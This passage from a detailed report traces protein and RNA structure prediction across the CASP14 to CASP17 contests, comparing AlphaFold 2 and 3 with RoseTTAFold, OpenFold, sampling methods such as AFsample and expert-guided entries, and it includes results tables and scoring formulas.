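| FEIG-R2 over Zhang-Server | 11.6 | 0.13 |
| tFold-CaT_human over tFold-CaT | 21.4 | 0.23 |
| MULTICOM over MULTICOM-DEEP | 40.7 | 0.44 |
| BAKER over BAKER-ROSETTASERVER | 44.6 | 0.49 |
| AlphaFold 2 over BAKER | 153.2 | 1.67 |

AlphaFold 2's lead is more than three times the largest of the other gaps and 13 times the FEIG-R2 gap. The other gaps overstate the value of human judgement, because human groups have more computer time than servers and can look at every server's models.

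On free-modelling targets, the hardest proteins, Baker's human entry had an average TM-score of 0.61. That was about 0.05 higher than the 0.56 averaged by Zhang-Server, the best server whose models the Baker experts could have started from. This is a better measure of what the experts added than their 0.23 lead over Baker's own server, which was weak on these targets and averaged 0.38. AlphaFold 2's lead over the human entry was also 0.23.

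FEIG-R2 is the clearest case because its starting point is known: Michael Feig's laboratory refined models from Zhang-Server. Of the 23 models for difficult domains that started with a GDT_TS above 50, 21 improved, by an average of 5 points. On T1094-D2 the score rose from 78.3 to 89.0, within 1.2 points of AlphaFold 2. *CASP14 Tertiary Structure Prediction Assessment*, the slides by Kinch, Pei and colleagues for the CASP meeting, had already shown that the models that started below 50 got worse. Refinement could improve a model with the right fold but couldn't correct a wrong fold, and AlphaFold 2's advantage was greatest on proteins where rivals had the wrong fold.

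Trying to pick the best server model wasn't reliable either. MULTICOM's human group did it well, which explains much of its gap in the table. Most human groups that worked this way beat the average server but not the best ones. On the difficult domains, Zhang's human group ranked just below his two leading servers.

A side project in 2020 suggests that the experts would have struggled to pick the best models even if AlphaFold 2's had been among their options. CASP groups pooled their predictions for ten proteins of the COVID-19 virus, and others ran programs on the pool to estimate each model's quality. When experimenters later solved two of the structures, DeepMind's models turned out to be by far the most accurate. Only one program had picked a DeepMind model as the best, and only for one target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues suspect that many of the programs failed because they favour models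 that resemble the others in the pool, and DeepMind's didn't.

DeepMind's staff also intervened by hand, but this raised the average GDT_TS by only about one point. Almost all of the 18-point lead on difficult domains must therefore come from the system DeepMind had built before the contest.

### Whether two thirds of the models matched experiment

According to the organisers' overview, AlphaFold 2's models were competitive with experiment, meaning a GDT_TS above about 90, for at least two thirds of the targets. DeepMind's own count is 58 of 92 domains (63 per cent), using the best of its five models for each. The share depends heavily on the kind of protein, and only 14 of the 38 difficult domains (37 per cent) had a first model above 90.

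Kryshtafovych and colleagues chose 90 as the threshold for matching experiment because, in earlier contests, even the best models of the easiest proteins levelled off at about that score. The organisers took this to be the limit set by errors in the experimental structures. In their 2020 data, however, the trend line starts at about 95, and many of the easy targets scored above that. The earlier ceiling must therefore have come partly from the models, which makes 90 a slightly generous threshold.

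There is good evidence, though, that experimental error accounts for some of the remaining differences. Agreement was worse for targets with blurrier X-ray data and for those solved by cryo-EM. Daniel Rigden, who assessed the refinement contest, examined 105 residues in seven targets where the best models and the experiment disagreed, and found that 64 lay close to a neighbouring copy of the protein in the crystal, which could have pushed them out of their natural position. Many surface residues in any crystal lie near a neighbour, so this finding would be more convincing with a figure for comparison. In another case, the experimenters corrected an alignment error in their structure with the help of a model.

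These doubts also affect the finding that AlphaFold 2 did slightly worse on proteins without templates. Most of those proteins' structures came from low-resolution X-ray data, cryo-EM or NMR, while 90 per cent of those in the easiest class came from good X-ray data. The organisers concluded that they couldn't tell whether the worse results were due to the method's weakness on unfamiliar proteins or to weaker experimental data.

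The claim also covers only the backbone. AlphaFold 2's error over all atoms was about 50% larger than its backbone error, and a high GDT_TS doesn't guarantee that a model is good enough for every purpose. T1053 is a bacterial kinase, an enzyme that binds the small molecule ADP. AlphaFold 2's model of the full 576 residues scored 89.4, but Kinch and colleagues note that a program that searches protein surfaces for binding sites did not find the ADP site in the model. In other targets, the network placed the side chains around zinc atoms and haem groups correctly, although it had no information that the zinc or haem was there.

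The organisers called the result a solution to the classical protein folding problem, at least for single proteins. Some researchers objected that AlphaFold 2 uses the sequences of a protein's relatives, whereas a real protein folds without them. The organisers replied in their overview that accuracy on the free-modelling targets of 2020 no longer fell when few related sequences were available, as it had in 2016 and 2018. That finding covers only a couple of dozen targets. In DeepMind's much larger test set, accuracy did drop when fewer than about 30 related sequences were available.

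Others objected that the system predicts the final structure but doesn't explain how the chain folds into it. The organisers answered that the structure can be predicted without knowing the pathway, which is fair if the problem is prediction but doesn't help someone who wants to understand folding.

### Where AlphaFold 2 failed

Another group had a better model than AlphaFold 2 on only four targets in the whole contest. On the difficult domains, five of its first models scored below 70:

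- **T1047s1 and T1047s2-D3** belong to a ring in the bacterial flagellum, a huge assembly in which T1047s1 swaps part of its fold with its neighbours. AlphaFold 2's model of T1047s1 scored 50.5, with the swapped part in the wrong place.
- **T1070-D1** comes from a viral tail fibre made of three intertwined chains. More than half of it only takes shape once the three chains are together.
- **T1027** is a luciferase, a light-producing enzyme from a marine animal, and much of it moves about in solution.
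- **T1029** is a small bacterial protein whose structure the experimenters had determined by NMR.

For the first three, the sequence of one chain doesn't fully determine its shape, and the competitors weren't told how the chains fitted together. Kryshtafovych and colleagues therefore hesitate to call the flagellar case a failure of computation. It is still a failure for a biologist, because the protein functions in the ring. CASP14's separate contest for protein complexes showed only small progress over 2018.

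NMR spectroscopy records signals from pairs of hydrogen atoms that lie within about 5 ångströms of each other. Researchers can use these raw signals to compare how well a published structure and a prediction fit the data. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did this in *Assessment of prediction methods for protein structures determined by NMR in CASP14*, using a score that is 0 for a random chain and 1 for the best fit that the data allow. On one NMR target, T1055, where AlphaFold 2's GDT_TS was 90, its best model fitted the signals slightly better than the experimenters' own structure did (0.63 against 0.58).

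On T1027, the experimenters' structures scored between 0.64 and 0.68, better than AlphaFold 2's best model, which scored 0.58. In the experimental structure, a helix from the start of the chain sits in the protein's core, but AlphaFold 2 put a helix from the end of the chain there. A few signals fit AlphaFold 2's version and not the experimental one, so the protein may sometimes take that shape, but the data show that it isn't the usual one.

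T1029, a target with 125 residues, most changes how to read the scores, because the mistake was in the experiment. No group's model had a GDT_TS much above 45. A server from Daisuke Kihara's laboratory came first and AlphaFold 2 third. The published structure had passed the usual quality checks, so the low scores looked like a failure by every group. According to *The accuracy of protein structures in solution determined by AlphaFold and NMR*, the list of signals used to determine that structure left out many that were present in the spectra.

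The investigators went back to the spectra, picked the signals again and recalculated the structure, using AlphaFold 2's model as a guide. The new structure closely resembles the model, but this is weak evidence by itself because they used the model to produce the structure.

A separate, more persuasive test compares how rigid each part of a structure should be with how rigid the NMR data indicate it is. On this test, 51 per cent of all CASP14 predictions for T1029 beat the best version of the original experimental structure, so AlphaFold 2 was far from the only group to do so. Even the recalculated structure was slightly less accurate than AlphaFold 2's.

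One of AlphaFold 2's two defeats on the difficult domains was therefore scored against the wrong structure. If its score on T1029 had been 90 instead of about 45, its average over 92 domains would have risen by only about half a point. The larger consequence is for CASP, which ranks models by their distance from an experimental structure. That works as long as the models have much larger errors than the experiments, and in 2020 this was no longer true for every target.

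A fourth NMR target, the membrane protein T1088, went to groups that wanted to combine prediction with experimental data. Huang and colleagues found that some groups that used no NMR data produced models that fitted the data better than models from groups that did use it. *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures* describes AlphaFold 2's model of this protein as an excellent fit.

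### How many years ahead

By 2020, the best of the other groups had passed AlphaFold 1. On the difficult domains, the best models from everyone except DeepMind averaged 66.5, while the top models in 2018, including some of AlphaFold 1's, had averaged 62. Baker's group alone averaged a TM-score of 0.61 on free modelling in 2020, compared with AlphaFold 1's 0.58 in 2018, though on different proteins. The best fully automatic entries for each difficult domain averaged 61, so a biologist could get results close to the 2018 record from servers, some of them open to the public. The other groups made this progress although DeepMind did not publish its full method until many months after the 2018 contest and released no code that others could run from start to finish on new proteins.

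AlphaFold 1's lead therefore lasted less than one round. The best scores outside DeepMind rose by 4.5 points in two years. At that pace, other groups would have needed roughly four rounds, or eight years, to make up AlphaFold 2's 18-point lead.

The eight-year estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The starting figure of 62 includes AlphaFold 1's own models, so the other groups progressed faster than the estimate assumes, and eight years is probably too long. But the last points before 90 require details that a correct fold doesn't supply, and they may come more slowly than the earlier ones.

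AlQuraishi's expectations give a similar figure. After the 2018 contest, he thought correct overall shapes were about four years away. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, he writes that he had expected scores above 90 for most targets only in the late 2020s. When he heard that DeepMind was about to declare the problem solved, he assumed its median score was about 80, which would have been two years ahead of his schedule. The actual median, 92.4, was about eight years ahead. His forecast covered the whole field, including DeepMind, and he was one of the people best placed to make it.

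## 2021 to 2022: the other teams adopt AlphaFold

DeepMind outlined the design of AlphaFold 2 at the CASP14 meeting at the end of November 2020 and released the program in July 2021. By the 2022 contest, most of the leading teams were using it.

### RoseTTAFold

Baker's laboratory had only the outline of AlphaFold 2 to work from. *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021) lists the five features the laboratory worked with: direct use of the aligned sequences, attention, separate tracks for the alignment and the residue pairs, direct adjustment of atomic coordinates, and end-to-end training.

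The laboratory tried many combinations. A network with two tracks did considerably better than trRosetta, the program behind its CASP14 entries, and adding a third track for the three-dimensional coordinates improved the results again. The laboratory called the three-track system RoseTTAFold. Its tracks exchange information throughout, while AlphaFold 2 computes coordinates after the Evoformer has finished and feeds them back only when it recycles.

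The developers did not have enough graphics memory to train the network on whole large proteins, so they trained it on two separate stretches of a chain at a time, 260 residues in all. As a side effect, the network learned to handle gaps in the chain, so it could also predict how two different proteins fit together, although it had trained only on single proteins.

In a test on the CASP14 targets that was not blind, RoseTTAFold beat the best 2020 servers and Baker's own human group, but not AlphaFold 2. It was tested blind in CAMEO, a project that continuously tests prediction servers on structures as experimenters deposit them. RoseTTAFold joined on 15 May 2021, five and a half months after the CASP14 meeting, and beat every other server there on 69 medium and hard targets. AlphaFold 2 was not yet public. RoseTTAFold's models also let crystallographers solve four structures that they had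 been unable to solve using known structures as a starting guess. Models from trRosetta worked for none of the four.

Baek and colleagues suggest several reasons why RoseTTAFold fell short of AlphaFold 2, including their smaller hardware and DeepMind's use of more computing for each prediction. They had heard that DeepMind used several graphics processors for days on a single protein. The code that DeepMind later released needs only minutes per model and is nearly as accurate, so the extra computing per prediction can't explain much of the gap.

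The gap was still large on new proteins. Proteopedia's *Theoretical models* summarises results from Moussad, Roche and Bhattacharya, who ran several programs with default settings on the CASP15 targets of 2022. AlphaFold 2 averaged a GDT_TS of 73. ESMFold, which works from a single sequence, averaged 61.6 and beat RoseTTAFold on more than 80 per cent of the targets, so RoseTTAFold was probably more than 11 points behind AlphaFold 2.

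AlQuraishi had guessed that academic groups would need five or six years to match AlphaFold 2 on their own. RoseTTAFold was published less than eight months after the CASP14 meeting, but it did not match AlphaFold 2, and its developers already knew which ideas had worked. It is therefore better evidence of how fast a strong laboratory can follow a known design than of how long academic groups would have taken to find one.

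### The release of AlphaFold 2 and OpenFold

The RoseTTAFold paper came out on 15 July 2021. That month DeepMind also published AlphaFold 2's method and code, and a database of its predictions opened to the public. DeepMind runs the database with the European Bioinformatics Institute, and it now covers more than 200 million proteins. Biologists without their own hardware could soon use ColabFold, a faster version of AlphaFold 2 that runs on Google's computers and handles chains of up to about 1,000 residues.

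DeepMind designed AlphaFold 2 for single protein chains. Researchers found that it could also predict some complexes of two proteins if they joined the proteins' sequences. DeepMind then retrained it on complexes and released the result as AlphaFold-Multimer.

Outsiders could run AlphaFold 2 but not retrain it, because DeepMind had not released the training code or the prepared training data, as *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization* notes. An academic consortium rebuilt both as OpenFold, its version of the program, and OpenProteinSet, a data set of about 5 million alignments. *Advances in AI for Protein Structure Prediction* estimates that preparing alignments on that scale takes millions of processor-hours.

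The developers trained OpenFold on 44 graphics processors and compared it with AlphaFold 2 on 90 domains from CASP15. According to *OpenProteinSet*, OpenFold averaged a GDT_TS of 73.8 (95 per cent confidence interval 68.6 to 78.8) and AlphaFold 2 averaged 74.6 (69.7 to 79.2). OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the domains.

This confirms that DeepMind's published method works for another team, but OpenFold isn't a fully independent rebuild. DeepMind had trained a first network to supply predicted examples. Doing the same would have taken too much computing, so the OpenFold team used AlphaFold 2 itself to predict about 270,000 structures and trained on those.

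### Single proteins at CASP15

DeepMind did not enter CASP15, which ran from May to August 2022 and also included RNA structures. A group using the name of NBIS, Sweden's national bioinformatics service, entered AlphaFold 2 with its default settings as a baseline. Its results are what a biologist would have got by installing the program and running it unchanged.

The table comes from *Tertiary structure assessment at CASP15*. It covers each group's first models for up to 109 domains. The assessors used a GDT_TS of 45 as the threshold for a correct fold.

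| Entry | Median GDT_TS | Domains at 45 or more | Domains at 90 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEZYFoldings | 89.65 | 94.4% | 49.5% |
| Yang | 89.26 | 97.2% | 47.2% |
| UM-TBM | 87.36 | 96.3% | 42.2% |
| ColabFold | 86.67 | 85.3% | 38.5% |
| Standard AlphaFold run | 85.88 | 85.3% | 34.9% |
| ESM-single-sequence | 77.71 | 77.4% | 20.4% |

PEZYFoldings, the overall winner, had a median only 3.8 points above the standard run's. The larger difference was in how often the fold was wrong. The standard run got it wrong on 16 of the 109 domains and UM-TBM on four. The standard run's failures also explain why AlphaFold 2's average on CASP15 targets, 73 to 75, is so much lower than its median.

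Nearly all the leading groups built on AlphaFold 2. UM-TBM used AlphaFold 2's predictions to guide the random search in I-TASSER. The best entry that didn't use AlphaFold 2 came from Baker's laboratory, which used a newer version of RoseTTAFold and finished 28th. Two of the top three entries were servers, which had not happened before in any CASP category.

The leaders gained mainly by finding more related sequences. Most groups scored below 50 on 18 domains, 17 of which had no template. Many of the hardest had few known relatives, and seven came from viruses, whose sequences change so fast that relatives are hard to recognise. Two small aphid proteins, T1130 and T1131, had no relatives in the main databases. A handful of groups still made good models of T1130, apparently because they found related sequences in the supplementary files of a published paper or in databases that others did not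 search. The assessors said that ideally every group would use one complete database, so that the scores would reflect the methods.

Some chains were hard to predict because they only take their shape next to a partner, a problem that more sequences would not have solved. *Improving AlphaFold2-based protein tertiary structure prediction with MULTICOM in CASP15* describes three such chains, which wind around one another in a larger complex. Cheng's group predicted the complex and took the single chains from it.

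No team did well on T1122, and the best first model scored 39. T1122 is an insect virus protein that packs unusually tightly into its crystal. Its first 30 residues touch four neighbouring copies instead of the core of their own protein.

A plain ColabFold run of the standard program ranked first when the assessors measured how well each group's models would help crystallographers interpret the X-ray data for 17 targets. The ordinary AlphaFold runs may have benefited from having some of the most accurate confidence estimates in the contest, because the assessors cut out the parts of each model that its maker had marked as unreliable.

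### Complexes at CASP15

The experts had more to add on complexes, where AlphaFold was weaker. CASP assessed these jointly with CAPRI, a separate blind contest for predicting how proteins bind to each other. Lensink, Brysbaert and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of AlphaFold on structure prediction of protein complexes*, report on 37 targets, scored as 38 units. For each unit, they graded the best of a group's five models as incorrect, acceptable (one point), medium (two points) or high quality (three points). Elofsson's group supplied a standard run of AlphaFold-Multimer.

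Groups produced high-quality models for about 40 per cent of the targets, compared with 8 per cent two years earlier. CASP's assessors used a different measure and a slightly larger set of targets. They found at least one successful model for 37 of 41 complexes (90 per cent), compared with 31 per cent in 2020, according to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*.

The top-ranked groups had an acceptable or better model for about 30 of the 38 units, or 79 per cent. The standard run came 15th. It failed on four units that nobody solved and on at least five more that some group did solve, so it succeeded on at most 76 per cent. The leaders therefore did not have many more correct models than the standard run, and part of their advantage lay in the quality of their models.

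The standard run's rank depended heavily on the scoring formula. It was 15th on CAPRI's points and 24th on the sum of a continuous quality score. In CASP's own ranking it was 31st, with a summed z-score of 12.3 against the winner's 35.4, according to *Estimation of model accuracy in CASP15 using the ModFOLDdock server*. It was 44th when Lensink and colleagues added up only positive z-scores. Many groups had used the same program and got similar results, so a small difference in quality could move an entry many places. No group stood out as AlphaFold 2 had in 2020, but PEZYFoldings and the groups of Česlovas Venclovas, Björn Wallner and Wei Zheng finished slightly ahead of the rest.

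Groups did worst on complexes containing antibodies or the smaller fragments called nanobodies. Proteins that have evolved together have paired changes in their sequences, but an antibody and the protein it binds have no such shared history. Groups did well on only two of these eight targets, and both had a template that showed where the antibody binds.

The leading groups improved on the standard run in several ways:

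- **Alignments.** AlphaFold-Multimer works from paired alignments, in which each row joins a relative of one protein to a relative of the other. Zheng's group added large numbers of sequences from environmental samples and tried many combinations of the two proteins' alignments. MULTICOM also used similarities in structure to find relatives that sequence searches miss.
- **Sampling.** Several groups produced far more than the 25 models per target that AlphaFold-Multimer makes by default.
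- **Selection.** Venclovas's group ranked its models with its own scoring method, which analyses the contacts between the proteins. MULTICOM combined AlphaFold's confidence score with a measure of how much each model resembled the others, as *Enhancing alphafold-multimer-based protein complex structure prediction with MULTICOM in CASP15* explains.
- **Docking.** Some groups still used older programs that fit separate protein models together. These gave Brian Pierce's group acceptable models for two nanobody complexes on which AlphaFold-Multimer had failed completely.

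Selection mattered because groups often generated better models than the five they submitted as their best. CAPRI runs a second contest in which groups pick the best models from a shared pool, to which each participant can contribute up to 100. For most targets, including T1187, a plant protein that pairs with itself, the picking groups had no clear advantage. But for H1129, a virus protein bound to its bacterial receptor, 12 of the roughly 15 picking groups found a correct model, while only 20 predicting groups, out of the 60 to 80 that usually took part, had one among their five. For one nanobody complex, Romina Oliva's group picked a medium-quality model that none of the groups supplying the pool had ranked among its own best five.

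### Wallner's mass sampling

Wallner's entry is the easiest to compare with the standard run, because he gave AlphaFold-Multimer exactly the same alignments and templates. Wallner (2023), in *AFsample*, describes a method that relies on dropout. When developers train a network, they often switch off a random part of it at each step, so that it learns several ways of reaching the same answer. They normally leave everything switched on when they use the network. If dropout stays on, every run uses a slightly different network and may give a different structure. AFsample works as follows:

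1. Take the standard alignments and templates.
2. Run the network with dropout on, switching off 10 to 25 per cent at random, depending on the part of the network.
3. Repeat this about 1,000 times in each of six settings. The settings use two versions of AlphaFold-Multimer, run with or without templates, and more recycling. Four of them apply dropout only in the Evoformer, because Wallner had found earlier that the network's confidence scores were then more reliable.
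4. Rank all 6,000 or so models by the network's own confidence, which is 0.8 × ipTM + 0.2 × pTM. The first term estimates how well the proteins sit relative to each other, and the second how good the whole structure is.
5. Submit the models that rank highest.

Wallner measured the results with DockQ, a score from 0 to 1:

DockQ = [ f + 1/(1 + (L/8.5)²) + 1/(1 + (i/1.5)²) ] / 3

Here f is the share of the true contacts between two proteins that the model reproduces. L is the error in the second protein's position when the first is overlaid on its true structure, and i is the error at the surface where they meet, both in ångströms. A model with 60 per cent of the contacts, an L of 8.5 and an i of 1.5 scores (0.6 + 0.5 + 0.5)/3, or 0.53. A model that scores below about 0.23 counts as incorrect.

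The standard run averaged 0.41 on the CASP15 complexes and AFsample averaged 0.55. Most of the improvement came from large gains on a few targets. The score rose by more than 0.4 on eight targets, which usually meant that a wrong model had become a very good one.

The nanobody complex H1144 shows why the number of models matters. Only five of AFsample's 6,000 models were high quality. If each run of the standard program had the same chance of success, a batch of 25 would contain a high-quality model about 2 per cent of the time. AFsample gave only three models a confidence above 0.8, and all three were correct.

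T1187 was a harder test of the ranking. AlphaFold predicts the single chain almost perfectly, but the standard run placed the two copies wrongly relative to each other. Of AFsample's 6,000 models, 38 were high quality. A third of the models with a confidence above 0.8 were wrong, but the top-ranked one was right, with a DockQ of 0.81. Baker's laboratory had the same problem in 2021, when it ran RoseTTAFold many times per protein. Some of the resulting models were better than those from a single run, but the program's accuracy estimates could not reliably identify them.

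Wallner credits the whole improvement to sampling. The shared alignments rule out better input data as the cause, but he also mixed network versions and recycled more, so the gain comes from more varied sampling as well as more of it. AFsample needs about 1,000 times the computing of the standard run, but one model takes a minute or less on a graphics processor, so a difficult target takes a few days. He recommends running the standard program first and sampling heavily only if its predictions have low confidence.

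### Judgement and computing

Earlier contests had compared AlphaFold with teams using other tools, but CASP15, in 2022, compared teams using AlphaFold with AlphaFold alone. The Baker laboratory's entry, which placed 28th, came closest to the earlier kind of comparison.

For complexes, much of the experts' advantage over a standard AlphaFold run came from more computing. *Modelling protein complexes with crosslinking mass spectrometry and deep learning* reports average DockQ scores for eight difficult CASP15 complexes: 0.14 for the standard program, 0.56 for AFsample and 0.62 for the best predictions in the contest. AFsample, which generates many more samples, thus closed almost nine tenths of the gap between the standard program and the best predictions. The standard program did badly on these complexes, so extra sampling had unusually large room to help.

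CASP's own ranking of complexes gives a rougher estimate. The best server had a summed z-score of 25.0, so a program without human intervention achieved a little over half of the winner's lead over the standard run. Human judgement contributed at most the rest, and probably less, as in earlier contests.

For single proteins, people contributed little during the contest. Liam McGuffin's group came sixth with a manual entry that relied on the group's own servers. One of these servers, MultiFOLD, beat both the single-chain and the complex versions of the standard run by every measure without manual help, according to *Prediction of protein structures, functions and interactions*. Searching a paper's supplementary files for sequences could turn a failure into a good model, as with the aphid protein, but this was possible for few targets.

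The teams applied their expert judgement mostly beforehand, in building their programs, as Baker's and Zhang's laboratories had before 2018. Wallner had chosen his settings while working on an earlier problem, how short peptides bind to proteins, and his method then followed fixed rules. The hand-built approaches did no worse. Wallner had more high-quality models than Venclovas, whose group combined AlphaFold with docking and its own scoring, but Venclovas had models for three more targets, two of them high-quality.

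## 2024 to 2026: CASP16, CASP17 and AI agents

DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024, just as CASP16 was beginning. AlphaFold 2 predicts only proteins, but AlphaFold 3 also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. It starts with the atoms in random positions and moves them step by step towards a plausible structure, a technique called diffusion that image generators also use. Anyone could run AlphaFold 3 through a free web server. Many teams built it into their own methods during the contest, and Arne Elofsson's group entered the server as a baseline.

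### Single proteins at CASP16

Automatic servers did as well as the expert teams on single proteins. The table, from CASP's *groups analysis*, shows the four leading entries on 84 domains.

| Group | Type | Summed z-score | Average GDT_TS | Domains with the best model of any group | Domains above 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang-Server | server | 36.3 | 87.6 | 6 | 69 |
| Yang | human | 35.4 | 87.6 | 7 | 70 |
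| Yang-Multimer | server | 33.5 | 87.1 | 1 | 68 |
| Zheng-Server | server | 32.8 | 87.1 | 0 | 69 |

Yang and Yang-Server come from the same laboratory, and their average scores differ by 0.05 points. The extra time and the freedom to intervene by hand therefore gave the laboratory no measurable advantage. In 2018, Zhang's human entry averaged 2.39 points more than his server.

The leaders were also close to the rest of the field. Yang-Server's total averages 0.43 standard deviations per domain, compared with 2.65 for AlphaFold 2 in 2020. Its average GDT_TS is almost the same as AlphaFold 2's 88.0, although on different proteins. The lead was most likely smaller because everyone now had AlphaFold or something built on it.

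The assessors' paper, *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment*, reports that every fold was predicted correctly by at least one group, though each of the four leading groups had one domain with a GDT_TS of 40 or less. Qian Cong, one of the assessors, wrote in slides for the meeting that the remaining errors cluster at the edges of proteins, in irregular stretches and where a protein touches a partner. Proteins from viruses and from organisms with complex cells, such as animals and plants, were harder to predict than the rest.

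Cong also noted that current methods don't respond well to mutations and truncations. Experimenters often work with a shortened version of a protein, and removing a piece can change the shape of the rest. A program that relies on an alignment of full-length relatives will probably still predict the shape of the full-length protein.

Even with AlphaFold 3 available, the assessors found only very slight progress since 2022. Groups also still had trouble telling which of their own models was best.

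### Complexes and antibodies at CASP16

For complexes, the assessors found that the leading expert groups still did significantly better than default runs of AlphaFold-Multimer and AlphaFold 3. The methods were much the same as at CASP15, though some groups also modelled parts of the chains instead of the full sequences.

More than 30 per cent of the complexes were very hard, especially those in which an antibody binds its target. A typical group got only about a quarter of these hard cases right. But an entry from the laboratories of Dima Kozakov and Sandor Vajda, who have long worked on docking, succeeded on more than 60 per cent of the antibody targets without relying mainly on AlphaFold. There were few antibody targets, so the percentage is uncertain, but the lead over the other groups was large.

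This is the clearest case since 2020 of a team beating AlphaFold users with a different tool. It also fits the explanation for AlphaFold's weakness on antibodies at CASP15, because a method that searches for a physical fit depends less on the alignment.

In its last phase, CASP16 gave every group a large set of AlphaFold models from the MassiveFold project, so laboratories without large computers could compete just by selecting from the set. Choosing the best models remained a bottleneck. MULTICOM and Daisuke Kihara's group led when the assessors scored the best of each group's five models, but their lead shrank when they were judged only on the model each group ranked first.

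### RNA at CASP15 and CASP16

RNA is a chain of four kinds of nucleotide. Stretches of the chain pair up into short helices, and biologists call the list of pairs the secondary structure. A predictor must also work out how the helices pack together, often through contacts between single nucleotides far apart along the chain. The Protein Data Bank holds far fewer RNA structures than protein structures, so neural networks have less training data for RNA.

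CASP first included RNA in 2022, with 12 targets, and human experts beat the deep-learning programs. Four of the targets were human-designed nanostructures with no known relatives, and some of the experts guessed the intended shapes from the sequences.

The 2024 round was much larger. Kretsch, Hummer and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of nucleic acid structure prediction in CASP16*, report on 42 targets containing RNA or DNA and 65 groups. For single molecules, they combined three z-scores, taking each group's best value among its five models:

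Z = 0.3 Z(TM-score) + 0.3 Z(GDT_TS) + 0.4 Z(lDDT)

The human groups Vfold, GuangzhouRNA-human and KiharaLab stood out. Vfold came first with and without templates, and it stayed first when the assessors changed the scoring formula. Twelve groups beat the AlphaFold 3 server on single molecules, and only one of them, Yang-Server, was a server.

AlphaFold 3 fell behind partly because it doesn't search for templates when it predicts RNA or DNA, and it ranked poorly on the targets that had them. It also ranked higher when the alignment contained more related sequences, coming 8th on targets with many and 19th on targets with few.

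The experts led, but accuracy was low. Groups found an acceptable fold, meaning a TM-score above 0.45, for 21 of the 36 single-molecule targets, and 19 of those 21 had a template. The assessors also compared RNA structures that two laboratories had solved independently. When both structures had reasonably high resolution, they matched each other with a score between 0.8 and 1.0, so 0.8 is a fair goal for prediction. Excluding RNAs with a template already above 0.8, predictions reached that score for only three targets, all well-studied molecules with a decent template and thousands of related sequences.

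### Servers against the best template

To compare contests with different targets, Kretsch and colleagues calculated how far the predictions improved on the closest known structure:

improvement = TM(prediction) − TM(best template)

Both terms measure similarity to the experimental structure. If the closest known RNA scores 0.60 and the prediction 0.66, the improvement is 0.06. The assessors picked the best template by comparing the experimental structure with every earlier RNA in the archive. Predictors could search only with the sequence, so an improvement of zero is a better result than it sounds.

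| | RNA-Puzzles and CASP15 | CASP16 | Probability of so large a change by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole field, without the four designed RNAs | 0.027 ± 0.014 | 0.060 ± 0.016 | 0.13 |
| Servers | −0.067 ± 0.012 | 0.022 ± 0.017 | 0.00008 |

RNA-Puzzles is an older blind contest for RNA. The field as a whole may not have improved between the earlier contests and 2024, but the servers clearly did. Before CASP16, their models were on average worse than the best template. In 2024 they were slightly better, but by a margin only a little larger than its uncertainty, so they may have done no more than match the templates. The gap between the servers and the whole field shrank from about 0.09 to about 0.04.

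### What the experts added on RNA

According to their own method descriptions, the top human teams increasingly used automated programs, especially the AlphaFold 3 server, to produce a varied set of models, and then chose among them by hand. The contest therefore compared people using AlphaFold with AlphaFold alone, as it had for proteins in 2022, but people made more difference on RNA than they had on proteins.

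Some of that difference probably came from reading earlier papers. Vfold did uniquely well on targets for which the standard search found few related sequences. For some of these targets, the papers contained a larger alignment, experiments on the molecule's function or a measured secondary structure.

Four targets from an RNA family called ROOL show how much such material could matter. The standard search found 551 relatives for one target, R1283, but only 43 for another, R1252, although published work had already placed both in a single large alignment. The best models scored 0.376 for R1283 and 0.284 for R1252, both below the threshold for a correct fold, so even groups that knew the literature didn't get its full benefit.

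Predictors found the overall fold of another large RNA, called OLE, without any usable template. They had many related sequences and published experiments on its function. This was the main sign in 2024 that template-free prediction of a long natural RNA is possible.

Experts also missed information that was available to them. The target R1205 is a piece of viral RNA that resists the enzymes that normally digest RNA. Known structures of related RNAs from other plant viruses contained a loop that no group predicted for R1205. In those structures, the nucleotide that slots into the loop belongs to a neighbouring molecule in the crystal, which may be why a search for templates in a single chain missed it. No group found the right fold for a small DNA molecule that binds dopamine, and its experimental structure also contradicted the pairing that earlier papers had proposed.

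Human skill made the least difference on secondary structure, which most groups predicted about equally well, and on common structural motifs, where AlphaFold 3 and Yang-Server matched the best human group overall. All groups predicted RNA pairs and complexes poorly. They accurately predicted the contact between chains for only one of the 11 targets made of several RNA chains, and that target had an excellent template.

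### CASP17

The organisers planned CASP17, the 2026 contest, around what deep learning still did badly. CASP wrote on its website that results from 2024 suggested a "performance plateau", and CASP17 concentrated on areas such as antibody complexes, RNA, drug-like molecules, membrane proteins and very large assemblies. Its call for targets told experimenters that, as a rule of thumb, a structure AlphaFold 3 models well is probably not hard enough for the contest.

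That rule makes CASP17 scores harder to interpret. Because the organisers asked for targets on which AlphaFold 3 fails, a lower average accuracy than in 2024 would not mean that the methods had got worse. Any lead the experts have over a standard AlphaFold 3 run would also be larger than a biologist should expect on ordinary proteins.

By June 2026, 269 groups had registered for CASP17, 195 of them human and 74 servers, according to CASP (2026). By then the organisers had released 35 RNA targets, compared with 31 protein targets in the first stage. In that stage, predictors had to work out the stoichiometry of each protein complex, meaning the number of copies of each chain. In the second stage, they were given the stoichiometry and could also use a new set of MassiveFold models.

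The results came out at a meeting in Rome at the end of November 2026. A joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, as Mao and Yang (2026), in *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, reported for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. Wei Zheng, whose group was among the leaders on complexes at CASP15, and Meng Xiangfei of the supercomputing centre led the team. It came first in:

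- single proteins, on both the combined score and the accuracy of the overall structure
- predicting the stoichiometry of complexes
- complexes overall and antibody complexes, in the first stage and in both stages together
- protein–nucleic acid complexes over both stages, among server groups only
- estimating the accuracy of other groups' models, for protein complexes and single nucleic acid molecules

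The team's system, EnsembleFold, collects additional related sequences, runs several prediction engines in parallel, then evaluates the candidate structures and chooses one. The team adapted it to Tianhe, an exascale supercomputer, which can do about a billion billion calculations per second. The system continues the approach that worked at CASP15 and CASP16, and using several engines makes it rely less on any one of them.

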